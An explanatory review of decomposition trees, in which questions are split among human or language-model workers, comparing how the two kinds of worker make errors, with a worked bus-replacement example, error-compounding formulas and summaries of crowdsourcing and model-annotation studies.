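# How Human and Language-Model Workers Fail Differently in Decomposition Trees

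## What a decomposition tree is and what its workers do

A decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. A worker splits the original question into several subquestions, gives each to another worker, and combines their answers to answer the original. Workers who receive subquestions may split them again in the same way, forming a tree with the original question at the root and the smallest questions at the leaves. The workers can be people or language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that write replies to written prompts), and a tree can include both.

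In a small example from *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, published by the research non-profit Ought in March 2018, a worker has to find 351 × 5019. She asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, and asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. A third helper adds those two numbers and the remaining 5019 and returns 1,761,669, which the worker gives as her answer. None of the helpers needed to know that the overall task was 351 × 5019.

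Each unit of work in such a tree is a node, and the person or model that does it is the node worker. A child answer is the answer to a subquestion, returned to the node the subquestion came from. At a combining node, the worker uses child answers to answer that node's own question. The root answer is the whole tree's answer to the original question, here 1,761,669.

### What a node worker sees

A decomposition tree differs from ordinary teamwork because it limits what each worker can see. In the design that Ought presented in a talk in May 2018, a worker opens a workspace that holds one question. The worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions, each of which goes to a different person in a fresh workspace. The time limit is short, for example 15 minutes. The worker sees nothing from the rest of the tree except the wording of the question and the answers to their own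 subquestions. Material too long to fit in a question, such as a book, is passed as a pointer, a reference that the worker can open a piece at a time. Each workspace has a budget that limits how much further work can be done beneath it.

Ought wanted these limits so that all the thinking would be on record and a machine could later learn to imitate it. Somebody who spends two weeks on a problem builds up an understanding that no transcript shows. With language models the usual reason is different. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, argue that a model's output becomes less reliable as the text in front of it grows. They set models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and gave each model call a single move and only the information which that move required. The run went past a million moves without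 an error. (It was a chain of steps, with no branches, but the limit on each worker's view was the same kind of limit.)

A worker sees only its own workspace, so it cannot tell when a reasonable-looking answer causes problems higher in the tree. Ought worried early on that the whole tree could go wrong even if every worker acted sensibly on what was in its workspace, because nobody sees all of it.

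### The four jobs

A node worker can do four jobs. Splitting means choosing the subquestions. Answering means replying to a question without asking anyone else. Combining means turning the child answers into an answer for the node above. Checking means deciding whether to accept an answer that somebody else produced.

One worker often does several of these jobs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a set-up in which a person picks the subquestions, a model answers them, and the same person combines the answers. This is awkward under strict time limits, because the person must wait for each reply, and stopping the clock while she waits gives her time to think beyond the limit. Ought preferred to hand the workspace to a new person each time an answer to a subquestion arrived. The person who combines the answers may then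 have only the notes to explain why the splitter chose those subquestions. A language model is in this position by default, since each new call starts from whatever text the experimenter supplies.

Checking answers is easy to leave out. In Ought's basic scheme, whoever receives a child answer is responsible for checking it, and if that person is not careful enough, a wrong answer from the middle of the tree can spoil the root answer. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a program that discarded replies whose form suggested a problem and chose among the rest by vote.

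### Why oversight researchers study trees

Researchers who work on AI oversight study trees because people may be able to check the small steps of work that is too large or difficult to check whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the hope of splitting a task that people judge badly into subtasks that they judge better, having people check those, and passing the judgements up to the main task. They are doubtful about existing schemes because some subtasks will still call for judgement on which experts disagree, and uncertain answers are hard to combine when the same hidden mistake may lie behind several of them. They still think splitting is useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole, but they call it an open question how far that holds for research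 on whether advanced AI systems are safe.

The hope rests on what came to be known as the factored cognition hypothesis. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, also from March 2018, puts it as a question. Can one compose "short and mostly context-free tasks" so as to solve "any cognitive problem at arbitrarily high quality", given enough of them and the right arrangement? (A context-free task is one that a worker can do without knowing about the wider problem.)

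Ought thought it reasonable to expect the answer to be no. If it were yes, enough people working in separate quarter-hours could achieve whatever one person achieves by learning a subject for years, even though none of them would learn it. The May 2018 talk begins with a weaker question, whether trees can match one person working over time on essentially all important tasks. It then moves on to whether a large enough tree could beat every other systematic method.

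A decomposition tree can supply plenty of labour. Ought's *Factored Cognition* has a thought experiment in which a person with 15 minutes can call on 100 copies of herself, each also with 15 minutes, which adds 25 hours of work. If each copy can call on 100 more, the second layer adds 2,500 hours. It is unclear whether work in such small pieces adds up to what one person would have done with the same hours.

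In 2018 there was little evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, but a hand-written program did the splitting, and they said their results did not address that question. In a progress update that July, Ought (2018) reported only informal trials by single users, though it later ran experiments with groups of people.

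To keep the question simple, Ought's formulation also assumes that all workers are well motivated and share the same background knowledge. It can then treat every worker as the same function, H, which takes in text and returns text. This assumption is reasonable for asking whether any tree could work in principle, but an experimenter who fills the nodes with actual people or models has to drop it.

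An error profile replaces it, which describes the kinds of mistakes a worker makes, how often, and under what conditions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the profiles of people and AI systems to differ. For example, an AI system that writes a test for another model might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. They expect human reviewers to have trouble spotting such mistakes, even ones that are easy to correct. The example illustrates their argument, but they do not measure how often either kind of worker makes mistakes.

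### An example: the town's buses

A town has to decide whether to replace its 12 diesel buses with electric ones, counting costs over ten years. The figures are invented, to keep the sums easy and the result close. The tree has nine nodes:

- Root: should the town replace the buses? Yes, by €120,000.
  - Energy saving: how much less would the town spend on energy in ten years? €2.52 million.
    - Distance: how far do 12 buses go in ten years, at 50,000 km a year each? 6 million km.
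    - Diesel cost: what does diesel cost per km? €0.60.
    - Electricity cost: what does electricity cost per km? €0.18.
      - Consumption: how much electricity does a bus use per km? 1.2 kWh.
      - Electricity price: what does a kWh cost? €0.15.
  - Extra purchase cost: how much more do 12 electric buses cost to buy? €2.4 million.
    - Price difference: how much more does one electric bus cost? €200,000.

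Five of these nodes answer directly. The other four split their questions and later combine the child answers. The electricity-cost node multiplies 1.2 by €0.15. The energy-saving node subtracts €0.18 from €0.60 to get €0.42 per km, then multiplies that by 6 million. The purchase node multiplies €200,000 by 12. The root then compares €2.52 million with €2.4 million. An experimenter could attach a checking node anywhere, for instance to redo the energy-saving arithmetic.

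Christiano and colleagues sketch a bigger tree that compares two designs for a public transit system. Their subquestions cover usefulness, cost and risk, and they point out that combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later. The bus tree leaves all that out, along with maintenance, charging stations and cleaner air, so every node has one right answer and mistakes are easy to trace.

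The root answer is yes by only a small margin. If the worker at the electricity-price node replies €0.17 instead of €0.15, electricity costs €0.204 per km, the saving falls to €2.376 million, and the root answer becomes no. That worker sees only a question about the price of electricity and cannot know that a two-cent error changes the root answer.

### From node errors to the root answer

The simplest rule for how errors add up takes a tree in which n nodes must all be right. If each is right with probability p, and whether one node is right has no bearing on the others, the probabilities multiply:

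$$P(\text{tree right}) = p^n$$

With 20 nodes that are each right 95% of the time, this gives 0.95^20, or about 0.36. For the nine nodes of the bus tree, it gives 0.63. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a run with no errors drops below one half at 69 steps. At 95%, that happens at 14 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that once accuracy is high, a small further gain allows a much longer run.

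The rule is a baseline that real trees depart from, partly because not every node has to be right. If the diesel worker in the bus tree had said €0.65 instead of €0.60, the root answer would still have been yes. The chance that every node is right is p^n, so a yes-or-no root answer will be right at least that often, provided the split was sound.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the rule in *APIFlow-Bench* on 19 language models, which had to complete jobs by making calls to simulated web services. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. On chains of 20 subtasks, their pass rate was 33 percentage points above the product of the subtask rates. Wan and colleagues conclude that errors do not compound independently, but part of the gap probably arises because many chains could succeed without 20 separate successes. They built the chains with few dependencies between subtasks, and a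 typical successful run needed only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks.

Dependence can also make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its accuracy on later steps. A tree reduces this effect because a node worker does not see the whole history, but the worker still receives wrong answers from its children. Bowkis and colleagues add that copies of one model share their training, which may make their mistakes more alike than those of different people.

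Suppose workers on 20-node trees are right at 95% of nodes on average. If the errors all fall in the same few trees, as many as 95% of the trees contain no error. If the errors are independent, about 36% of trees contain none. If each tree has exactly one error, no tree is error-free. Two workers with the same node accuracy can therefore produce very different root answers, so a single accuracy figure is a poor substitute for an error profile.

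A study usually runs many trees and infers something from them, for example that deeper trees do better. That inference is its experimental conclusion. A few wrong root answers may not change the conclusion, but a change of workers can reverse it. Suppose a study compares nine-node trees with 20-node trees on the same questions. With workers who are right 95% of the time, the rule gives 63% of the small trees and 36% of the large ones free of error, so the large trees start 27 percentage points behind. With workers who are right 99% of the time, the figures are 91% and 82%, a gap of about 10 points. If the benefit of finer splitting is between 10 and 27 points, small trees will do better with the first group of workers and large trees with the second, even though the questions and the trees are the same.

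## Setting up a fair comparison of human and model workers

To find out whether people and models fail differently, an experimenter has to give both the same node under the same conditions. By default, a person sees a web page, remembers the previous question and may look something up, while a model receives a string of text and starts each call afresh. If their answers differ, any of these conditions could be the reason.

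### The same node for both

A matched version of the electricity-price node in the bus tree gives human and model workers the same question wording, accompanying material if there is any (such as a tariff sheet), reply format (a price in euros per kWh, to the nearest cent) and budget, and gives them nothing else.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave three human coders and 13 models identical codebooks, which are written rules for sorting texts into categories, for tasks from 14 political science studies. The human coders could not discuss hard cases or look anything up, because discussion would have given them shared interpretations that the models never received. This made the comparison cleaner but probably made the people worse at the task, since a normal coding team trains together and settles its disagreements first. A small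 flaw is that the codebooks' wording may have suited the models, because GPT-5.5, one of the 13, helped to draft them. The main findings held when Nakamura and colleagues repeated the analysis on three studies that had their own detailed codebooks.

Software can help match the conditions for human and model workers. *Artificial Effort* (2026) generated each task as an ordinary web page and sent the model the page's contents, including the instructions and image. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the solution exactly. *Human Agent*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for tasks on a Linux computer, gives a person the same dataset, isolated machine and scorer that a model gets, and records the session.

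Even when people and models get the same text, people carry over what they learned from earlier items, and they get tired. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) avoided this by giving each participant two practice items, then a single sentence with a single question. This design takes a lot of people, because the study needed ten answers for every sentence-question pair, or 5,380 in all. Comparing only first attempts needs fewer people. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* because the people in their data had up to three tries at each puzzle, with feedback after each, and the models had no feedback.

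The budget is the hardest thing to match. In the sentence study, each word appeared for 400 milliseconds and people had five seconds to answer, a limit with no obvious counterpart for a model. Model budgets are usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and there is no way to convert minutes into tokens.

The budget can determine whether people or models score higher. LeGris and colleagues ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at three reasoning settings. It solved 25% of the puzzles at low, 51% at medium and 72% at high, while people solved about 60% on a single attempt. An experimenter would have concluded that people are better at these puzzles after testing only the medium setting, but that the model is better after testing only the high one. It therefore makes sense to report the minutes people had and the tokens the model had, and to run the model at more than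 one budget. Recording the cost of each answer, as *Artificial Effort* did for models, at least gives a unit that applies to both.

### Which people to use

Nakamura and colleagues' three coders were PhD students and the paper's own authors. The team also gave the same codebooks to 165 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The crowd workers agreed with the PhD students less than the models did. Using the crowd workers as the human side of the comparison would therefore give a very different picture of how people do this work. On two of the tasks, the team also obtained labels from subject specialists and found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with the specialists more than with each other.

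Crowd workers can do better than they do in many comparisons. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier studies for comparing GPT-4 with badly managed crowds, often on data that was already online when the model was trained. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for crowd work, required them to pass a qualification task, and removed those who did badly after each batch. The 415 workers labelled 3,177 pieces of recent research abstracts, with 20 labels per piece from each of two interfaces. The best combination of interface and voting method reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4.

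The model narrowly beat a filtered crowd that cast many votes per item, which is different from beating one person at one node. A fair report states how the experimenters selected the people, how many people answered each item, and whether they selected the models in a similar way.

The right choice of human workers depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. Bowkis and colleagues describe a hope about people who judge pieces of AI safety research, and crowd workers' mistakes are weak evidence about the mistakes those people would make. Crowd workers may be good enough for a node like the electricity price.

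### Keeping models out of the human nodes

If human workers ask a model for the answer, the experiment compares models with models. The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and checked its results against logs of typing and pasting. They concluded that workers had used a model for 33–46% of the summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries from 44 people, and the lower figure has a confidence interval of 20% to 45%. They also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model.

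The newest estimate is far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, to 712,930 submissions across more than 127,000 studies, so they did not have to guess from the text. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it on at least one submission, the top 5% accounted for 64% of the cases. The sample biases the figure upward because everyone in it used ChatGPT weekly, and downward because the histories leave out every other AI service.

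The two estimates are compatible because one covers a single tempting task and the other averages over everything people do on a better platform. The platform matters a great deal. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in summer 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

A 1% rate of model use is a bigger problem in a tree than in a survey. If each node counts as one submission and the model-assisted submissions are spread at random, about 18% of 20-node trees will contain at least one assisted node. At a 33% rate, practically every tree will. Because a few workers account for most of the model use, capping the number of nodes each person can take would limit the number of assisted nodes.

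An experimenter can also ask people not to use a model, which is easy and seems to help. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), a follow-up to the 2023 study, found that a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use on Prolific from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request to use "your own words" did little. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI, they flagged none of them for using it, but they had flagged only four out of 50 without the request.

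Blocking copy and paste is riskier. On Mechanical Turk it reduced suspected model use, but Xu and Malkin still estimated that use at 27.5% or more, and 29% of the participants gave useless replies such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking also removes the best sign of model use, which is pasting. Asking people afterwards doesn't replace that evidence, because in the follow-up study only 11 of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of model use admitted it.

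Short answers make detection harder still, because workers can easily type an answer like "€0.15" instead of pasting it. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own detector does not screen. For nodes with short answers, it is probably safer to use people the experimenter knows or can watch.

### Coding the errors

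Accuracy alone will not show whether two workers fail differently, so the comparison also needs to sort wrong answers by type. At the electricity-price node, an answer of €15 suggests that the worker confused cents with euros, and €0.17 might mean that the worker read the wrong line of the tariff sheet. At least two coders should sort the answers using the same list of categories. They should not know which kind of worker gave each answer, or they may find the mistakes they expect. Researchers should therefore pool the wrong answers, remove anything that identifies the source, and shuffle them before coding begins.

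Removing the names may not be enough to hide which replies came from a model. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study read the survey answers and judged which ones a model had written. Copying, pasting and self-reports also indicated model use for 80% of the participants they suspected. The flagged answers were more polished and detailed, and their median length on one open question was 31 words, compared with 12 for the others. Coders can use the same clues without meaning to. Requiring short replies in a fixed form removes most of these clues. For longer replies, the experimenter can ask the coders at the end to guess the source of each reply, then report how often they were right.

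It also helps to separate errors that come from the worker from errors that come from an unclear question. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to do this for answers on an ordered scale. They first divide errors by size, with one step from the right answer counting as a boundary error and two or more as a conceptual one. Then they give the model's instructions to a separate pair of people and see how often they make errors of each size. If people err at rate h and the model at rate m, the part of the model's error rate that they put down to the task is

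$$T = \frac{h}{h+m}\cdot m$$

and the rest belongs to the model.

Dividing errors by size is useful because a large error is more likely to change a parent's answer. The formula is harder to defend because it ignores which items people and the model got wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of items, it attributes 5 points to the task and 5 to the model, whether or not the items overlap. But if they were wrong on exactly the same items, the task looks like the whole problem, and if they were wrong on entirely different ones, there is little sign that the task is a problem at all. An experimenter who has both sets of answers should therefore compare them item by item. The human test also used experts with no time limit, to prevent fatigue and haste. That suits a test of the task, but it leaves out some of the ways people fail in a real tree.

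### What the direct comparisons found

The early comparisons mostly found differences. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), students rebuilt several crowdsourcing pipelines with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. A crowdsourcing pipeline passes a job through a series of small paid tasks, and so resembles a decomposition tree. The model needed explicit priorities for competing aims, such as shortening a text while keeping it accurate, which people balanced without being told. People needed different support, which the original pipelines provided through interfaces that restricted what they could do and checks for disagreement between workers.

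Results also varied with how well each student understood what the model could do, so the study partly measured the students. The model is long out of date, and we would need to test different wordings to learn whether current models still need their priorities spelled out.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, surveyed 107 papers and used a model to rebuild three crowd workflows for making a taxonomy, shortening text and writing a story. They concluded that randomness in a model's output does not replace the diversity of a crowd. Repeated calls to one model all sample from the same source, so they lack the variety that comes from people's different backgrounds. Their story-writing workflow needed more explicit steps than the crowd version to produce varied output.

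Later data from Xu and Malkin's participants show a similar pattern. The answers that a model had probably written were more alike in meaning than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35. A comparison therefore needs a range of models to show how models behave in general, since 20 replies from one model show only how that model behaves.

In the study by He and colleagues, the crowd was better than GPT-4 at recognising sentences that report findings, but GPT-4 was better at the other four categories. The overall accuracy figures don't show this difference. Combining the two sets of labels raised accuracy to 87.5%, higher than either achieved alone.

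Three studies from 2026 find considerably more similarity between people and models, which counts against the premise that they fail in different ways. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. On the seven tasks where the PhD students agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement with each other was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

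People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, when two students agreed on a text, the models matched the third student 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the figure fell to 66%, on a yes-or-no question where guessing gives about 50%. The crowd workers also disagreed more on those texts. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and the codebooks. This is good evidence that people and models both struggle with unclear questions, but the figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and these tasks often have no certain right answer. The study is therefore weaker evidence about nodes like those in the bus tree, where one answer is right.

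Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. People chose the right ending 71% of the time. The kinds of scenario that were hard for people were also hard for models, with a correlation of 0.89 for the model that fitted people best. Both people and models were swayed by details that should not matter. For example, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder when told that it is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove. When stew replaced coffee, fewer than 1% said that it gets colder, though what a reader should assume about stew is debatable. Carelessness does not explain the errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat theirs when they saw the same question again.

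LeGris and colleagues examined the errors most closely. They used ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle. The researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

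The method accounted for about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the model and its setting. In these errors, both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to base a choice on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This mistake made up 45% of the explained human errors and 43% to 64% of the explained model errors.

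However, people and models mostly made these mistakes on different puzzles. Per-puzzle solve rates for people and a given model correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. For a tree, this difference may matter more than the similarity. Replacing a person with a model may produce the same kinds of error at different nodes, and the bus tree shows that the effect of an error depends heavily on which node is wrong.

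Nakamura and colleagues found shared difficulty, while LeGris and colleagues found very little. A likely reason is that the political texts were hard because the texts themselves were ambiguous, whereas an ARC puzzle has a definite answer and is hard only for a solver who lacks the right idea.

The studies also seem to disagree about stronger models. In Studdiford and Lupyan's scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above people, and their answers followed the human pattern less closely. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on 56 puzzles that people and every model had gotten wrong. The classifiers could identify errors from the weaker model settings, but did little better than chance with the stronger ones. Both results make sense if a strong model avoids many human mistakes but fails in much the same way as people on the puzzles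 it still gets wrong. The ARC comparison used mid-sized models with downloadable weights. The best models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so repeating the comparison with them would require harder ones.

### Whole trees

All of these comparisons concern single tasks or fixed pipelines. No published study seems to have run a whole decomposition tree twice, once with people doing all the splitting, answering and combining and once with models doing it. Evidence on how the root answer changes will have to come from worker substitution.

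*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came reasonably close to a fair comparison of human and model workers. Its model summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People supplied examples and ratings for training, but they did not work through a tree of their own for comparison. The model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

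Tools for a paired run have existed since at least October 2022, when Ought released ICE, a software library for building trees of model calls. In "machine" mode a model answers the questions, and in "human" mode the same program puts them to a person. A third mode shows the person the model's answer as a default, which would spoil a comparison because the person's reply would depend on the model's.

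## How human workers fail: effort, misreading and fatigue

The best records of people failing at decomposed work date from 2010 to 2018, when researchers split jobs among paid crowd workers or volunteers. The records are old, but they predate chatbots that could have done the tasks for the workers.

### Too little work and too much

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening, proofreading and other editing. After dealing with 8,809 workers, they settled on a rule of thumb that roughly 30% of the results are poor when a task is open-ended, meaning that the worker decides what to change. Their counts roughly support this. Of 126 suggestions for shortening a text, 37 (29%) were ungrammatical, as were 28 of 62 proposed proofreading corrections (45%).

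If each of the bus tree's nine nodes were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the tree would have a 4% chance of containing no error. The 70% figure is surely too low for the bus tree, because looking up a price is easier than rewriting a sentence. But a tree whose nodes require free writing would be likely to contain errors.

Some workers did as little as they could. One who was asked to proofread an error-filled paragraph from a school essay added a single character. Others did too much, such as a worker who was asked to reword one phrase and replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms, leaving the sentence ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues think both kinds of worker want to show the requester that they have done the job, and that without clear guidelines they make either a minimal change or far too many. Workers also introduced new errors, and one wrongly called the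 novel *Of Mice and Men* a movie.

A fixed reply format, such as a price to the nearest cent, stops a worker from giving ten answers to the electricity-price question, but it doesn't stop a worker from typing the first number on the tariff sheet.

Soylent's remedy was to split the editing job into three stages, called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first marked places that could be cut, and the program kept any place that at least two of them had marked. For each place, five other workers then rewrote only that text. Five new workers voted to throw out rewrites that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The first two stages are separate because a lazy worker who can choose what to fix will choose the easiest thing, so the program gives each worker in the second stage a particular sentence to fix.

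In shortening, the voting stage removed 19 of the 37 ungrammatical suggestions but also 15 grammatical ones, some of which may have deserved removal for changing the meaning. This reduced the share of ungrammatical suggestions only from 29% to 20% (18 of the remaining 92). In proofreading, the three stages together found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of those, even though nearly half of the proposed corrections were bad. The shortening figures cast doubt on Bernstein and colleagues' conclusion that workers are much better at checking than at writing, since checkers misjudged grammar 26% of the time, almost as often as writers made ungrammatical suggestions (29%). Picking the best of several corrections is probably easier than judging each one.

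### When the workers build the tree

Soylent's researchers designed the split themselves, whereas *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) left it to the workers. Turkomatic ran a loop called price-divide-solve. A worker saw a task and its price and decided whether it was simple enough to do for that money. If it was, a worker solved it. If not, a worker divided it into simpler tasks, and each of these went through the same loop. Another worker then merged the answers. Because the crowd did the splitting, answering and combining, Turkomatic is the early crowd experiment closest to a full decomposition tree.

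Without supervision, the process was only partly successful. Workers kept dividing some tasks into smaller pieces and never got to solving them. Other tasks stalled because nobody took up one of the pieces, and votes by other workers did not reliably catch bad plans. Workers could also misread a task. If somebody wanted a list of department chairs, meaning the heads of university departments, a worker deep in the tree might return a list of furniture. That would be a reasonable reading if nothing else the worker could see mentioned a university, so it would be hard to say how much the worker was to blame.

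A little arithmetic shows how easily subdivision runs away. Suppose every split produces k subquestions, and workers split a share s of the questions they receive and answer the rest. Each question then leads to ks new ones on average. If ks is below 1, the expected size of the whole tree is

$$\text{expected number of nodes} = \frac{1}{1-ks}$$

and if ks is above 1, the tree may never end. With three subquestions per split, workers who split 20% of questions produce trees of 2.5 nodes on average. At 30% the average is 10 nodes, and at 33% it is 100. Anything over a third risks a tree without end. A good split makes questions easier on the way down, so that s falls with depth and the tree closes. Turkomatic's trouble was that workers' splits did not always do this. The payments may have made it worse, since if dividing a task earns about as much as solving it, dividing is the easier money.

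Ought's workspace budgets would have stopped the endless trees without improving the splits. Experimenters who use a budget should record how often workers reach it, because a forced answer at the limit can hide a planning failure.

Some people may be skilled at splitting tasks, but an open call may not reliably find them. Kulkarni and colleagues found that results improved substantially when the requester could watch the tree grow and correct it. This is useful for getting work done, but it is a warning for studies of decomposition trees, because a requester who repairs plans midway sees the whole tree, which no node worker should.

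### Ten minutes each

Ought's relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, divided work by time. Each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that call for a short program, then left their notes and code for someone new to the problem. In total, 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four.

Those 48 hours come to about 290 turns, or seven per problem, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought guessed that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or two to nine turns. The relay probably did worse than single programmers would have, but many chains were too short to tell, and nobody tested solo players on the same problems under controlled conditions. Ought made the same points and added that players might improve with practice.

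One player later recalled problems where the notes had grown to ten pages, and reading them used up the whole ten-minute turn. If catching up takes eight of the ten minutes, each turn adds two minutes of work, and a problem that needs an hour of work takes 30 people. Turns went well when the previous player had left a clear next step that made sense by itself. For example, one problem about prime numbers required a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

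The longest chain involved 41 people and almost seven hours of work, and it failed. The problem required the program to keep track of which digits had appeared in a number, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as not yet seen. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure. This doesn't show that the players were careless, since none of them had the job of checking, and ten minutes was very little time to find one bad line in a long program written by strangers.

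The lessons of the relay carry over only partly to trees, because a relay is a chain. Each relay player inherited everything that came before, so the reading grew with every turn. In a tree, a node worker reads one question and a few child answers. The wrong line might have been the whole output of one small node, and a parent could have tested it on a few numbers. But tree workers usually can't read the original problem, as relay players could. In 2019 Ought moved on to actual trees, including an experiment on judging arguments.

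### Small pieces without the hand-over

The relay had people work in short stretches and also take over from strangers. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of small pieces alone. Each of its 110 participants did one kind of task both whole and in pieces. One group added up the ten prices on a receipt, both all at once and by adding one price at a time to a running total. Another group sorted seven lines of ten numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained, and in the split version compared two lines at a time. A third transcribed 30 seconds of an audiobook, both whole and in five parts.

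People made fewer errors in all three tasks when the work was split into pieces, but they were slower overall. The receipt task took about 42 seconds longer in pieces, partly because people had to type a running total after every item. Transcription took no longer in pieces. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people already split the recording themselves by pausing it as they typed. When a task was left whole, people could use any method and tended to pick a fast one, whereas the split version required a more careful one.

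Participants also found the pieces easier, and 77% preferred them. Some versions of the tasks interrupted people with small sums they had to solve. These interruptions slowed people down on the whole receipt but barely slowed them on the split one.

This result is encouraging for the answering job, but the researchers chose splits that they knew would work, so participants never had to split a task themselves, which is where Turkomatic's crowd failed. One person also did all the pieces of a task, so nothing got lost between workers. Together with the relay, the result suggests that working in small pieces doesn't hurt people's performance on simple tasks, and that problems start with the hand-over and the plan. Because the split tasks took longer overall, a comparison that gives people the same total minutes for a tree as for the whole question will penalise the tree.

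### Whether people tire

An experimenter who fills a tree with people will need some of them to do many nodes, and it seems obvious that their work will get worse. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) expected this too in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, which used millions of descriptions, questions and checks that Mechanical Turk workers had produced over months for a large set of images. They studied workers who had done at least 100 tasks of one kind (five hours of work or more) and judged correctness by the majority vote of other workers.

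The quality of the work changed little over a worker's time on the task. Image descriptions were 97.9% correct at the start and 96.6% at the end. Questions and answers about images went from 88.4% to 87.5%, and checking went from 88.1% to 89.0%. The checkers also became about 25% faster.

Workers' phrases became slightly more repetitive, a small sign of decline that accuracy does not measure. About 7% of the workers describing images wrote phrases that were true but so generic that they would fit almost any picture. A node worker could do the same by answering every question about costs with "it depends on local conditions", and a scorer who marked only false statements would not catch this.

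The study has two limits. Workers could stop whenever they liked, so those who got tired or bored may have taken a break or left before reaching 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also compared the beginning and end of a worker's whole time on the job, often spread over weeks, so their results provide little evidence about the third hour of one sitting.

Quality does decline within a single sitting in some settings. Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, followed millions of answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. When somebody wrote several answers in a row, the last was about 20% shorter than the first, and the asker was about 10% less likely to accept it as the best answer. In sessions of four answers, for example, acceptance fell from about 36% to under 33.5%. Experienced users declined as much as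 newcomers, though their answers were better throughout, and people improved over months. Quality can therefore fall within a sitting and still hold steady or rise over a career, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Tiredness may not explain the decline, because people choose which questions to answer and may begin with the one they know most about.

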